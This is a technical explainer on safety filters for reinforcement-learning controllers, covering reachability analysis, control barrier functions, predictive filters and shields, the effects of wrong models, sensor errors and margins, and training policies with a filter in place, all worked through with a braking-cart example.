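Computing times in these tests were short enough for many machines. Model predictive shielding took 1.3 ms per decision in the hallway and 2.6 ms in a driving test with an eight-variable model of a car. Gatekeeper took 10.9 ms in the hallway when it tested the switching times one after another and 1.3 ms when it tested them in parallel. In the driving test it took 3.6 ms without parallel computing, because it tests the longest switching time first, and that one passed.

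### Computing the largest safe set

A simulation tests one particular fallback controller. Reachability analysis determines whether any controller could keep the device safe, and it produces the best fallback controller at the same time. It starts from a margin function ℓ(x), which is negative in the failure set and zero or positive elsewhere. For the cart, the distance d will do. The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin that the device will ever have if the controller does the best it can and disturbances such as wind do their worst. A computer finds it by working backwards in time:

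V_k(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_w V_{k+1}(x′) }

Here x′ is the state that follows x under action u and disturbance w. The calculation starts at the end of the period considered, where V equals ℓ. The smallest margin from now on is the lower of the present margin and the smallest later one. The controller chooses u to make the smallest later margin as large as possible, and w then takes the value that makes it as small as possible.

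For the cart at 5 m and 4 m/s, without disturbances, V starts at 5 m. Looking one period ahead lowers V to 4.61 m, since the cart moves 39 cm even under full braking. Looking ten periods ahead lowers it to 2 m, and looking twenty ahead lowers it to 1 m. V then stops changing because the cart has come to rest. This final value is the margin d − v²/4 that the earlier sections derived by hand.

The safe set contains every state where V is at least zero. The filter lets an action through if V will still be at least zero one period later, whatever the disturbance. Otherwise it substitutes the action that makes V as large as possible. This is the perfect filter. Its mathematics goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. Isaacs showed that you can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pursuer catches an evader, by computing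 a quantity, such as how close the pursuer gets.

The computer usually stores V on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 50 points per variable, the cart's two variables require 2,500 grid points. Six variables require about 16 billion, and the twelve that describe a drone's position, orientation and motion would require more than 10²⁰. According to Hsu and colleagues, the method is limited to systems with at most six continuous variables.

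A neural network can approximate V for larger systems. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists uses in walking robots, air traffic control and car racing. But an approximation can be positive where the true value is negative, so a filter that relies on it alone cannot guarantee safety. The network is easier to train when it learns from the size of the margin and not just from whether the device failed, because near misses then provide information too.

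### A correction by formula

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues needs neither a fallback controller nor a search. It assumes that a sensor reading c, such as a temperature with an upper limit C, responds to the action in proportion over one period:

c(next) ≈ c(now) + g·a

The action a is a list of numbers, and g holds the effect of each on the reading. A small neural network computes g from the state. The allowed actions then lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the shortest way back to it runs along g. Moving the action by λ times g lowers the predicted reading by λ(g·g), so the filter divides the predicted excess over the limit by g·g:

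λ = max(0, (c + g·a − C) / (g·g)), corrected action = a − λg

Suppose a tank of water is at 24°C with a limit of 25°C, and the policy outputs settings of 2 and 1 for two heaters. Each unit on the first heater raises the temperature by 1°C over the next period, and each unit on the second raises it by 0.5°C. The predicted temperature is therefore 26.5°C, which is 1.5°C over the limit. Since g·g is 1.25, λ is 1.5/1.25 = 1.2, and the filter reduces the settings by 1.2 and 0.6, to 0.8 and 0.4. This lowers the predicted temperature to 25°C. The filter reduces the first heater's setting more because that heater has a larger effect on the temperature per unit.

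With several limits, the filter computes λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. This gives the nearest allowed action if at most one limit constrains the action at a time. Dalal and colleagues found that this assumption caused no problems even in corners, where an object is close to two walls. The calculation takes three lines of code and negligible computing time.

The network that computes g can be tiny; one layer of ten neurons was enough for all four simulated tasks. Its prediction error was a poor guide to safety. Training on episodes that each repeated a single random action made its predictions of the readings more accurate than training on episodes where the action changed at every step, but the safety layer worked less well. The filter needs data on what unusual actions do, and average accuracy does not measure whether it has that data.

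The method is weakest at handling inertia. When the action is zero, the formula predicts that the reading will not change, but a cart coasting at 4 m/s moves 40 cm in one period. Even an exact one-step prediction would come too late. If the cart were 10 cm from the wall at that speed, the correction would be to brake at 60 m/s², which the actuator cannot do. The formula would still give this correction because it does not include the actuator's range.

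Dalal and colleagues allowed for inertia by moving the limits inwards. In the spaceship corridor, which was 1 unit wide, corrections began 0.05 units from each wall. A fixed gap suits devices that react quickly or move slowly. For a cart with a top speed of 4 m/s, the gap would have to be about 4 m. That would keep the cart needlessly far from the wall when it was moving at only 0.5 m/s. The engineer could instead apply the formula to the margin d − v²/4, but this requires a model of the brakes, and the method was meant to avoid needing such a model.

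### Control barrier functions

A filter that acts only at the edge of the certified set intervenes late and abruptly. A control barrier function spreads the intervention out. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the certified set, and the filter limits how fast it may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −κh

The constant κ sets the permitted rate. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If h always falls as fast as the rule permits, it shrinks exponentially and never becomes negative. (Some papers, including Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, reverse the sign, so that h is negative where the device is safe.)

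For the cart, the margin d − v²/4 can serve as h. Under an acceleration u it changes at a rate of −v − vu/2, so the rule becomes

u ≤ −2 + 2κh/v

At 5 m and 4 m/s, h is 1 m. With κ = 1 per second, the cart must immediately brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. With κ = 4 it may coast, and with κ = 8 it may accelerate at 2 m/s² as the policy proposes. A smaller κ therefore makes the filter intervene earlier. In a digital controller, κ must stay below one divided by the control period (10 per second for the cart), or h could fall below zero before the next check. In the second control period, when h is 0.18 m, a filter with κ = 8 brakes at 1.3 m/s², slightly harder than the 1.1 m/s² of the exact calculation.

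Most machines have several actuators, so many different actions can satisfy the rule. The filter then looks for the one nearest to the policy's proposal. If the state changes at a rate f(x) + B(x)u, the problem is to

minimise |u − u_policy|² subject to ∇h·(f(x) + B(x)u) + κh ≥ 0

and to the actuator limits, where ∇h is the slope of h. This is a quadratic program, with a squared distance to minimise and constraints that are linear in u, and standard solvers handle such problems efficiently. For the cart, the solution is simply the lower of the proposed acceleration and the bound above.

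Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, built such a filter for a robot arm with seven joints and a humanoid with nineteen. One quadratic program enforces limits on joint position, speed and torque, and keeps the robot's parts from hitting one another. It chooses joint accelerations, because all of these limits are linear in them. The limit on a joint's position q, with a maximum of q₊, takes the form

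acceleration ≤ −λ × speed + (λ²/4ζ²)(q₊ − q)

where λ sets how quickly the joint may approach its limit and ζ, which is at least 1, sets the damping.

This formula works for any joint, but it does not account for the available torque. For the cart with ζ = 1 and λ = 2, it requires braking at 3 m/s² at the starting state, although the cart can stop in time with the 2 m/s² it has. With λ = 3, it requires only 0.75 m/s² at first, but if the policy keeps pushing against the limit, the required braking rises to 2.2 m/s² about 0.6 s later. The quadratic program then has no solution, because one constraint requires more braking than another permits. Muraccioli and colleagues note that the guarantee then no longer holds and safety depends on other mechanisms.

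A barrier function that accounts for the actuator limits avoids the conflict, but there is no general method for finding one. Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods, including derivation by hand and learning from expert demonstrations, tend to work only for restricted classes of system. One alternative is to use the reachability value V, which is a valid barrier function wherever it is smooth. Another is to simulate the fallback controller and use the smallest margin along the simulated path as h. On the cart, both give d − v²/4 again.

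The simulated version is called a backup control barrier function. It was the slowest filter that Kim and colleagues timed in the driving test, at 27.9 ms per decision, and it took 10.3 ms in the hallway. The filter has to calculate how changing the current action would affect the margin at many points along the simulated path. The quadratic program can then make a small correction to the policy's action, whereas model predictive shielding can only accept or replace it.

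### Planning a way back

A predictive safety filter does not need a ready-made fallback controller for every situation. It plans a new escape in each period. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have a solver choose a sequence of N actions that will

minimise |u₀ − u_policy|

subject to the model of the device, with every planned state and action within its limits and the last state in a terminal safe set. In that set, a simple controller is known to keep the device safe indefinitely. Apart from having no objective for the task, this is ordinary model predictive control, so the filter carries out only u₀ and plans again in the next period. If the policy's action can be the start of some safe plan, u₀ equals that action and the filter changes nothing.

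If the horizon is 25 periods and the terminal set is the cart at rest, then in the second period the solver would plan to brake at 1.1 m/s² for one period and fully after that. The horizon has to be long enough for the device to reach the terminal set. Over a ten-period horizon the cart can slow by only 2 m/s, so no plan starting at 4 m/s would end with it at rest.

Sometimes the solver finds no plan, even though it found one a period earlier. The filter then follows the earlier plan, which still leads to the terminal set, and shortens the horizon by one period each time the solver fails. If the solver keeps failing, the device reaches the terminal set, where the simple controller takes over. When the model is uncertain, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits on the planned states because the real device may drift from the plan.

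Planning a fallback can certify more actions than simulating a fixed fallback controller. Suppose an action would leave a car too close to an obstacle to brake in time, but still able to swerve around it. A filter whose only fallback is braking rejects that action, while a filter that plans may find the swerve and allow it.

The filter must solve an optimisation problem in every control period. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) showed, with an earlier design for devices with linear models, that established solvers for model predictive control are fast enough for real-time use. The computation is much heavier for nonlinear machines with many variables and complicated constraints.

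### Shields

A shield is a safety filter for devices that can be described with a finite number of states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute one by treating control as a game against the environment. The algorithm first marks the unsafe states. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, depending on how the environment responds, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The shield allows only actions that lead to unmarked states however the environment responds.

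Consider a coarse version of the cart that moves at 0, 2 or 4 m/s and can change speed by at most 2 m/s per one-second period, with distance measured in whole metres. Braking from 4 to 2 m/s covers 3 m, and braking from 2 m/s to rest covers 1 m. The first pass marks distances of 0, 1 and 2 m at 4 m/s, and 0 m at 2 m/s, because the cart collides even if it brakes. The second pass adds 3 m at 4 m/s, because braking from there leads to 0 m at 2 m/s, which is already marked. The third pass adds nothing. The cart therefore needs at least 4 m at 4 m/s and 1 m at 2 m/s, which matches the stopping-distance formula. At 4 m/s, the shield forbids coasting at any distance below 8 m.

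All of this happens before the machine runs, in time proportional to the size of the model. During operation, the shield only looks up which actions are allowed. It can then mask the forbidden actions before the policy chooses, or overwrite the policy's choice if it is forbidden. Masking leaves the final choice to the policy but requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, while overwriting works with any algorithm.

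Shields can also enforce rules about sequences of events. In Alshiekh and colleagues' original work, the designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". Suppose the cart must stay at 2 m/s or below for ten periods after it passes a warning light. A filter that receives only the cart's distance and speed cannot enforce this rule, because those numbers don't indicate whether the cart passed the light recently. Software therefore translates the rule into a small automaton, in this case a counter that runs from ten down to zero, and combines it with the model of the cart. This multiplies the number of states by eleven. States in which the counter is running and the speed is too high count as unsafe, and the algorithm above handles them like any other unsafe states.

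No shield can give an absolute guarantee of safety if the environment can always force a failure. For example, a gust of wind might push a drone into a building from almost anywhere. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the device could afterwards keep the probability of failure within the next h steps at or below a chosen threshold. Könighofer and colleagues point out that this rule lets risk accumulate, because the shield calculates the risk as if the device will act cautiously after the present action, then does the same at the next step. With a threshold of 10%, it may allow an action with a 10% risk four times in a row, for a total risk of 34%. Counting the risks already taken would prevent this, but shields that do so tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

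Current methods can compute shields for models with billions of states, and designers can shrink a model by leaving out anything that does not affect safety, such as the drone's destination. But dividing continuous variables into cells causes the same exponential growth that limits reachability analysis. Oh and colleagues distinguish shields, which use finite models, from safety filters, which use the original, usually continuous, states.

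### Comparing the methods

Every guarantee in the table assumes that the device starts in the certified set and behaves as the filter's model predicts.

| Method | What it needs | How it intervenes | What it guarantees | Computing cost and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A trusted controller and the region where it can recover | Hands over to the trusted controller | The device stays in the region | Very low while running, but the region is often small |
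| Simulated fallback | A fallback controller, a simulator and a terminal safe set | Replaces the action | The fallback controller always remains available | About 1 to 11 ms per decision in Kim and colleagues' tests; suits large states |
| Reachability value | A model and bounds on disturbances | Replaces the action at the edge of the safe set | Safety from every state where it is possible | At most about six variables on a grid |
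| Linear safety layer | Recorded data on how actions change each reading | Nearest action, by formula | None, and inertia requires extra distance | A few multiplications |
| Control barrier function | A valid function h and a model | Nearest action, by quadratic program | Safety while the program has a solution | Low while running, but h is hard to find |
| Predictive filter | A model, a terminal safe set and a solver | Nearest action that starts a safe plan | A safe plan always remains available | An optimisation every period, heavy for complex devices |
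| Shield | A finite model and a formal rule | Masks or replaces the action | The rule always holds, or fails with limited probability | A look-up while running; up to billions of states |

Simulating a safe manoeuvre is a sensible first choice for a machine that has an obvious one, such as braking to a standstill. The engineer does not have to find a barrier function or run a solver, and the method can handle more variables than a grid can. A barrier function is a better fit for a robot arm that continually works close to its limits, because frequent switching between two controllers would make its motion jerky.

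Some machines have no simple fallback manoeuvre that works from most states. For example, a walking robot that has lost its balance cannot just stop. Hsu and colleagues describe using a second neural network, trained only to keep the device safe, as the fallback controller. This network does not have to be reliable, because the filter simulates its behaviour, allowing for disturbances, before approving each action. If the network is poor, the filter certifies fewer states and intervenes more often, but it still rejects any action after which the network fails to keep the device safe in the simulation.

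## What does a safety filter need to know, and what if it is wrong?

The proof that a filter keeps a device safe under any policy applies to a real machine only if the proof's assumptions hold there. The failure set must contain everything that counts as failure. The sensors must measure the state accurately enough, and the model must bound how the device can move. The actuators must deliver the commands they receive, and the filter must finish its calculation within the control period. The device must also be able to stay in the certified set. If any of these conditions fails, the cart can hit the wall even if the filter calculates correctly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines in the physical world, gives a similar list.

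### Wrong limits and wrong measurements

Suppose someone leaves a pallet on the track, 1 m in front of the wall, but the filter's failure set contains only the wall. The policy keeps accelerating, and the filter starts full braking 4.59 m from the wall, at 4.2 m/s. That would stop the cart 18 cm short of the wall, but the cart hits the pallet at 1.8 m/s. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a certified set represents physical safety only if it excludes every failure state. Tests that use the filter's own list of failures cannot reveal the omission.

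Small measurement errors matter because a filter may act at the last possible moment. In the same state, the cart is 4.59 m from the wall and needs 4.41 m to stop. If its true speed is 4.3 m/s instead of the measured 4.2 m/s, it needs 4.62 m and hits the wall.

Measurements can also be out of date. *FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter for a humanoid robot whose laser scanner measures obstacles 10 times a second. The filter acts 50 times a second, so it uses each scan for five decisions. With the same scan rate, the cart moving at 4.2 m/s would cover about 42 cm between scans, more than twice its 18 cm margin.

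Some sensors do not measure the state directly. A camera image, for example, does not directly give the distance to an obstacle. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) therefore trained a neural network as a humanoid's safety filter, which estimates safety from images and laser scans. Li trained it in simulation, then fine-tuned it on data from the real robot. The errors of such a network have no known bound.

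Noise can also reduce the benefit of looking further ahead. *λ-Reachability* (2026) describes safety estimates that researchers trained in simulation and applied to data from a real humanoid. In one test they threw balls at the robot, and a motion-capture system tracked the balls and the robot accurately. In another they pushed the robot, and the estimates relied on the robot's own noisy sensors. Looking further ahead helped less in the second test, possibly because noise made the robot's future movements harder to predict.

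If the measurement error has a known bound, the filter can check the most dangerous state that fits the reading. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends barrier functions that simulate a fallback to devices with estimation errors and limited actuators. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) found that the bound is difficult to choose. In their simulation, about 65 delivery drones had to stay 100 m apart by changing speed, while satellite positioning errors of up to 60 m in each direction hid the danger.

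A barrier-function filter that checked the worst case hardly reduced near-collisions. When it assumed the largest errors but the actual errors were small, it overrode nearly every action without making the drones safer. Zongo and Wei blame their hand-designed barrier function, which covered only the next second and interrupted manoeuvres the policy had learned to carry out over many seconds.

They then gave the policy the worst-case positions and speeds as its input and did not modify its actions. Averaged over all the error levels tested, near-collisions fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode. This method relies on the policy responding sensibly, so it provides no separate guarantee. The results also depended on the assumed error bound. A small bound gave little protection, and the best one raised the near-collision rate from 0.02 to 0.08 when positioning was accurate.

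### A wrong model of the device

Now suppose the sensors are perfect but the worn brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², while the filter's model still uses 2 m/s². At 4.59 m from the wall and 4.2 m/s, the filter computes a stopping distance of 4.41 m and approves the state. The cart actually needs 5.88 m, so it hits the wall at about 2 m/s even though the filter brakes fully from then on.

With these brakes, the cart was outside its safe set from the start, because it needed 5.33 m to stop from 4 m/s and had only 5 m. Full braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed to 1 m/s. The filter instead allowed one more period of acceleration, which doubled it to 2 m/s.

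A filter can also make the device more sensitive to model errors. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) analyses an aircraft that exceeded its pitch-rate limits under its ordinary controller. A barrier-function filter kept the aircraft within those limits, but while the filter was active, the control loop's phase margin approached 0° and its gain margin approached 0 decibels. These margins measure how much extra delay and how much error in the strength of the response the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. When they are close to zero, even a small model error can make the loop unstable.

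### Commands the device cannot carry out

Actuators can respond late or weakly, and the filter sometimes commands more than they can deliver. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where safety conflicts with actuator limits, so that the filter's quadratic program has no solution. For devices with linear models and linear limits, it provides tests that engineers can run in advance to find a region where a solution exists.

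A common remedy is a slack variable, which lets the filter break a constraint at a price. If the rule requires the acceleration u to be at most b, the filter instead chooses u and s to

minimise (u − u_policy)² + Ms² subject to u ≤ b + s

where s is the size of the violation and M is its weight. At 5 m and 4 m/s, the cart's barrier function with κ = 1 requires braking at 1.5 m/s², while the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². With M = 10, the filter brakes at only 1.2 m/s², although the brakes could deliver 1.5. With M = 1,000, it brakes at just under 1.5. The slack variable has turned a hard limit into a penalty, so the designer again has to choose a weight. One way to avoid unnecessary violations is to try the hard constraint first and allow slack only if there is no solution.

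Slack also hides the reason for the conflict. The joint-limit formula from the previous section, with λ = 3, can require braking at 2.2 m/s² when the brakes can deliver only 2 m/s². With slack, the cart brakes fully and still stops in time, because the formula required more braking than was necessary. At 3 m from the wall and 4 m/s, the same filter also brakes fully, but the cart hits the wall at 2 m/s. The program returns an answer in both cases, although only the second state is outside the safe set.

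When failure is unavoidable, a filter can still try to limit the damage. *FAITH* describes a filter that, when it finds no safe action, moves towards the one with the lowest predicted peak harm. The filter reduced harm in simulation, but it has no formal guarantee, and the tests on a real humanoid robot did not measure harm or the effects of sensor noise and delays.

A safety filter must answer on time as well as correctly. If it misses its deadline when the cart is at 4.59 m and moving at 4.2 m/s, and the motor repeats the previous command, the cart accelerates for another 0.1 s. It then hits the wall at 1.6 m/s, even if every later command is to brake fully. Engineers can reduce this risk by making the actuators follow the last approved fallback plan unless a new approval arrives in time.

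### Where certified sets come from

The remaining assumption is that the certified set is invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, the filter has an action that keeps the device in it. The stopping-distance formula ensures this for the cart. Grid calculations can provide such a set for devices with up to about six state variables. For devices with more, engineers often train a neural network to approximate the set, but the approximation may include states from which failure is unavoidable.

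Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) trained a safety filter with ordinary reinforcement learning in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*. In each step without a failure, the learner receives up to 1 point, with more for being farther from failure. Entering the failure set at step t brings a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)) points, where γ is the discount factor. The penalty grows over time to cancel the discounting. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 points at the start and about 273 after 100 steps.

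If learning is exact, the best return is positive throughout the safe set and negative wherever failure is unavoidable. The filter can therefore reject any action with an estimated return below zero and choose the action with the highest estimate instead. On a simulated device much like the cart, with accelerations of up to 2 m/s², the learned safe set lay entirely inside the exact one.

A harder test used a simulated car that had to steer around a forbidden circle. Without a filter, the policy avoided violations in only 1.7% of episodes. After the researchers raised the rejection threshold from 0 to 67, the filtered policy avoided them in every episode across ten training runs. They then applied the filter to four policies that had been trained without it. An exact filter would have prevented violations by all four. This one did so for three, including one that acted at random, but the fourth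 still had violations in 1.2% of episodes, which Sue and colleagues attribute to randomness in the actions that the filter substitutes.

Oh and colleagues compared two learned filters on a simulated wheeled robot with more than 40 sensor readings. One filter relied on a network's estimate of whether an action was safe. It led to fewer violations during training than either Constrained Policy Optimization or an ordinary learner, but did not eliminate them. The other filter used model predictive shielding, which simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback controller. It had no violations in either of two tasks, with five random seeds each. Because the robot was simulated, the experiment did not test the filter against errors in a model of a real machine.

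### Proving that a learned certificate is valid

Researchers usually train a barrier function by penalising a network at sampled states where it violates the required inequalities. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out that this alone does not make the network a certificate, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, calls the problem an important challenge. Even if the network satisfies the inequalities at a million sampled states, infinitely many others remain unchecked. Training a policy with the filter in place can make the filter's errors more dangerous, because the algorithm reinforces any action that earns reward, including one the filter should have rejected.

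Formal verification has to cover every state. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into small regions, which are triangles when there are two state variables. For each region, it computes upper and lower bounds on the network's output and slope, and on the device's motion. If the certificate's inequalities hold even with the least favourable bounds, they hold everywhere in the region. If the bounds show a violation, the certificate is invalid. If the result is inconclusive, the algorithm splits the region and tries again.

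For one network with two layers of 64 neurons, this took 1.66 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for an established solver. Another network of the same size took 36 minutes and required more than three million regions. The benchmarks were small by robotics standards, and included a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables.

Verification can also guide the training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) searches for whole regions where the certificate fails and retrains the network on states from them. When the search finds no more failures, a formal verifier checks the entire domain. If the search missed any failures, the verifier has to find them, which takes extra time. Verifying such networks is NP-hard, so the time needed can grow very quickly with their size. The certified filter had no violations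 in simulation or when driving a small autonomous race car on a real track.

The proof concerns a neural-network model of the car under one particular backup controller, so the guarantee holds for the real car only if the model matches it everywhere in the certified set. A verified filter for the cart would have the same limitation. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the proof still holds for the model but does not guarantee that the real cart is safe.

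*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate verification step. Its training loss covers whole sets of states, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid.

Much larger systems can be certified if they are monotone, meaning that a state that starts higher than another in every variable stays higher. The cart is monotone because, if two carts carry out the same commands, the one that starts closer to the wall and moving faster stays closer and faster. A safety proof for one state therefore also covers many less dangerous ones. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses this to certify a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. Many robots are not monotone because their parts swing back and forth.

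Another solution is to keep the part that needs verification small. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a large network that processes images and instructions and passes a short summary to a small safety module. The module also receives the safety-related measurements and produces the final action, so the verifier does not have to analyse the large network.

### Why margins make the device timid

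When engineers know that the model or the sensors may be wrong, they add margins for the worst case, and these margins can grow much faster than the errors. For example, a tailwind that may accelerate the cart towards the wall by up to 0.5 m/s² reduces the guaranteed braking from 2 m/s² to 1.5 m/s². At 4.2 m/s, the distance the filter requires then rises from 4.41 m to 5.88 m. If the wind may add up to 1 m/s², the distance is 8.82 m, and if it may add up to 1.5 m/s², the distance is 17.64 m. If the wind could match the brakes, the filter could not certify any speed towards the wall.

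Margins for different errors also add up. The table shows the distance required at a measured speed of 4.2 m/s as the engineer adds each margin.

| Allowance added | Distance required |
|---|---|
| None | 4.41 m |
| Braking may be as weak as 1.5 m/s² | 5.88 m |
| True speed may be 0.1 m/s higher than measured | 6.16 m |
| True distance may be 0.1 m shorter than measured | 6.26 m |
| Brakes may respond 0.1 s late | 6.69 m |

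The four problems are rarely all at their worst at once, but a filter meant to guarantee safety has to allow for that case. As a result, the cart starts braking about 2.3 m earlier than necessary when everything works perfectly. The margins would also keep the cart from ever reaching a charging socket on the wall, because the required distance is 11 cm even at a measured speed of zero.

Sue and colleagues needed a large safety margin when they moved their filter to a real machine, a silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats metal coils inside it. The limb had to stay within 30° of vertical, but their best model had a typical error of about 15°. They raised the filter's threshold to 90, which made it reject many actions it had estimated to be safe. They report that the limb stayed within the limit and describe the filter as very conservative.

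### Shrinking the margins with data

If the errors come from a lack of knowledge, measurements can reduce them. A Gaussian process, for example, is a statistical model that gives a range for each prediction, narrow near past measurements and wide elsewhere. After a few test stops, it might estimate the cart's braking at 1.9 ± 0.3 m/s². A filter that uses the lower end, 1.6 m/s², must allow 5.5 m for braking from 4.2 m/s. If more stops narrow the range to 1.9 ± 0.1 m/s², the filter can allow 4.9 m.

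According to Oh and colleagues, such methods generally need a rough model and an initial safe set with a backup controller, and they require a lot of computation for large problems. Their guarantees hold only with high probability.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* describes learning the model, the filter and the policy in turn. The model is a group of neural networks, and disagreement between them indicates where it lacks data. The filter learns inside the model to avoid failures and these uncertain regions. The filtered policy then collects new data on the device, which shrinks the uncertain regions, so the next filter is less restrictive.

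On a simulated cart that had to balance a pole and reach a distant goal, the method caused at most one failure in each of ten runs. On this task and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables, the other methods tested caused at least 100 times as many failures during training. The researchers had to collect an initial set of data separately. On the walking robot, the region where the model was reliable expanded less, and performance stopped improving. The method has no formal guarantee on the real device, because the models can agree with each other and still be wrong.

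If the model is updated while the machine runs, the filter has to work before the update is complete. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) applies the safety limits to a known reference model, while an adaptive controller makes the real device follow it. As the controller adjusts, the filter keeps a margin for the difference between the device and the reference model.

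The cart with worn brakes shows why this margin is necessary. Under full braking, its computed margin should stay at 18 cm, but after one period it falls to 8 cm. By the time this drop reveals the fault, the cart can no longer stop in time. The filter would need data on the brakes from earlier stops. Gentle stops might not help, because worn brakes or a wet track may affect only hard braking, so the engineer may have to schedule a full brake test well away from the wall.

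## Does a safety filter cost performance?

Safety margins make the cart brake earlier than it has to, which makes every trip longer. Oh and colleagues proved that an ideal filter does not limit what a policy can learn, as long as the policy trains with the filter in place. Many researchers had suspected that any filter would, however accurate. With real filters, the performance loss depends on how many safe actions the filter blocks and how the engineer combines the filter with training.

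### How a filter can get in the way

A filter removes useful actions whenever its certified set is smaller than the safe set. Suppose the cart starts at rest 50 m from the wall and has to reach it as quickly as possible without a collision. On the fastest safe trip, it accelerates at 2 m/s² for 25 m and brakes at 2 m/s² for the rest, which takes 10 seconds. If the filter is designed for brakes that can deliver only 1 m/s², because the track might be wet, the cart has to start braking after about 17 m. The trip then takes 12.2 seconds even on a dry track, and training cannot shorten it.

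A filter can also distort learning, because the device carries out a different action from the one the network proposed. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad warned that this can leave the learned policy suboptimal (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, 2020). When the cart is 4.59 m from the wall and moving at 4.2 m/s, for example, a projecting filter allows only accelerations of −1.13 m/s² or lower. Proposals of −1, 0 and 2 m/s² all become −1.13 and lead to the same next state and reward, so the learner cannot tell that −1 was nearly acceptable and 2 was far off. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect action aliasing.

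The third complaint is chattering, which affects other filters as well as Simplex when the policy keeps pushing against a limit. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) measured it on a small Crazyflie drone. The drone swung back and forth near the boundary by 16.3 cm on average with a predictive filter that minimised only the current correction. A filter that simulated the policy ten steps ahead and minimised the total correction over those steps intervened earlier, and the swing fell to 3.6 cm. Chattering can also cause violations, because the model's errors may then be larger than those engineers measured during smoother motion.

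### Training inside the filter

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the device. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter passes on when the policy proposes a in state s. In the filtered decision process, the next state and the reward depend on that action:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

Here P gives the probabilities of the next state and r gives the reward on the unfiltered device. The state space is the safe set. The policy may propose any action, and it needs no information about the filter, because the filter's effects show up in the outcomes of its actions, as those of friction and inertia do.

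The theorem assumes a perfect filter, one that changes an action only if the device might otherwise leave the safe set. With such a filter, the device never leaves the safe set during training, whatever actions the learning algorithm chooses. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one. If a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible, then that policy, run through the same filter, has a return within ε of that of the best policy that never fails.

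The proof of the last part compares two equations. The best return V from each state of the filtered process satisfies

V(s) = max over all proposals a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

The filter turns every proposal into a safe action, and the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it, so the maximum over proposals equals the maximum over safe actions. The best return with the filter therefore satisfies the same Bellman equation as the best return of a policy that never fails. Because of discounting, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the two returns are equal.

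When the cart's policy always proposes full acceleration, a projecting filter lets the cart accelerate for about 25 m, then makes it brake as late as possible. The trip takes about 10 seconds. No safe trip is faster, so this crude policy is optimal in the filtered process.

The theorem compares the filtered policy only with policies that never fail. If a designer can accept an occasional failure, an unfiltered policy may earn more reward. The theorem also requires that training episodes start in the safe set and that the device and the reward stay the same over time. The convergence result relies on existing proofs, such as the one for Q-learning with a table of values, and training with deep networks generally has no such proof.

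If a filter refuses some safe actions, the same argument shows only that training can find the best policy the filter permits. For the cart with the wet-track filter, that policy makes the trip in 12.2 seconds. The theorem does not limit the resulting loss in performance, and it does not cover how long learning takes.

### Tests in Safety-Gymnasium

In a July 2026 conference paper, Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on the Car from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, the simulated wheeled robot they also used in the comparison of two learned filters described in the previous section. In the Goal task, the Car had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

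The policies were trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that reuses old experience. Each ran with either the rollout filter, which simulates the fallback controller for up to 100 steps, or the value filter, which uses a neural network's estimate of safety. The baselines were Constrained Policy Optimization and soft actor-critic without a filter, where a violation ended the episode.

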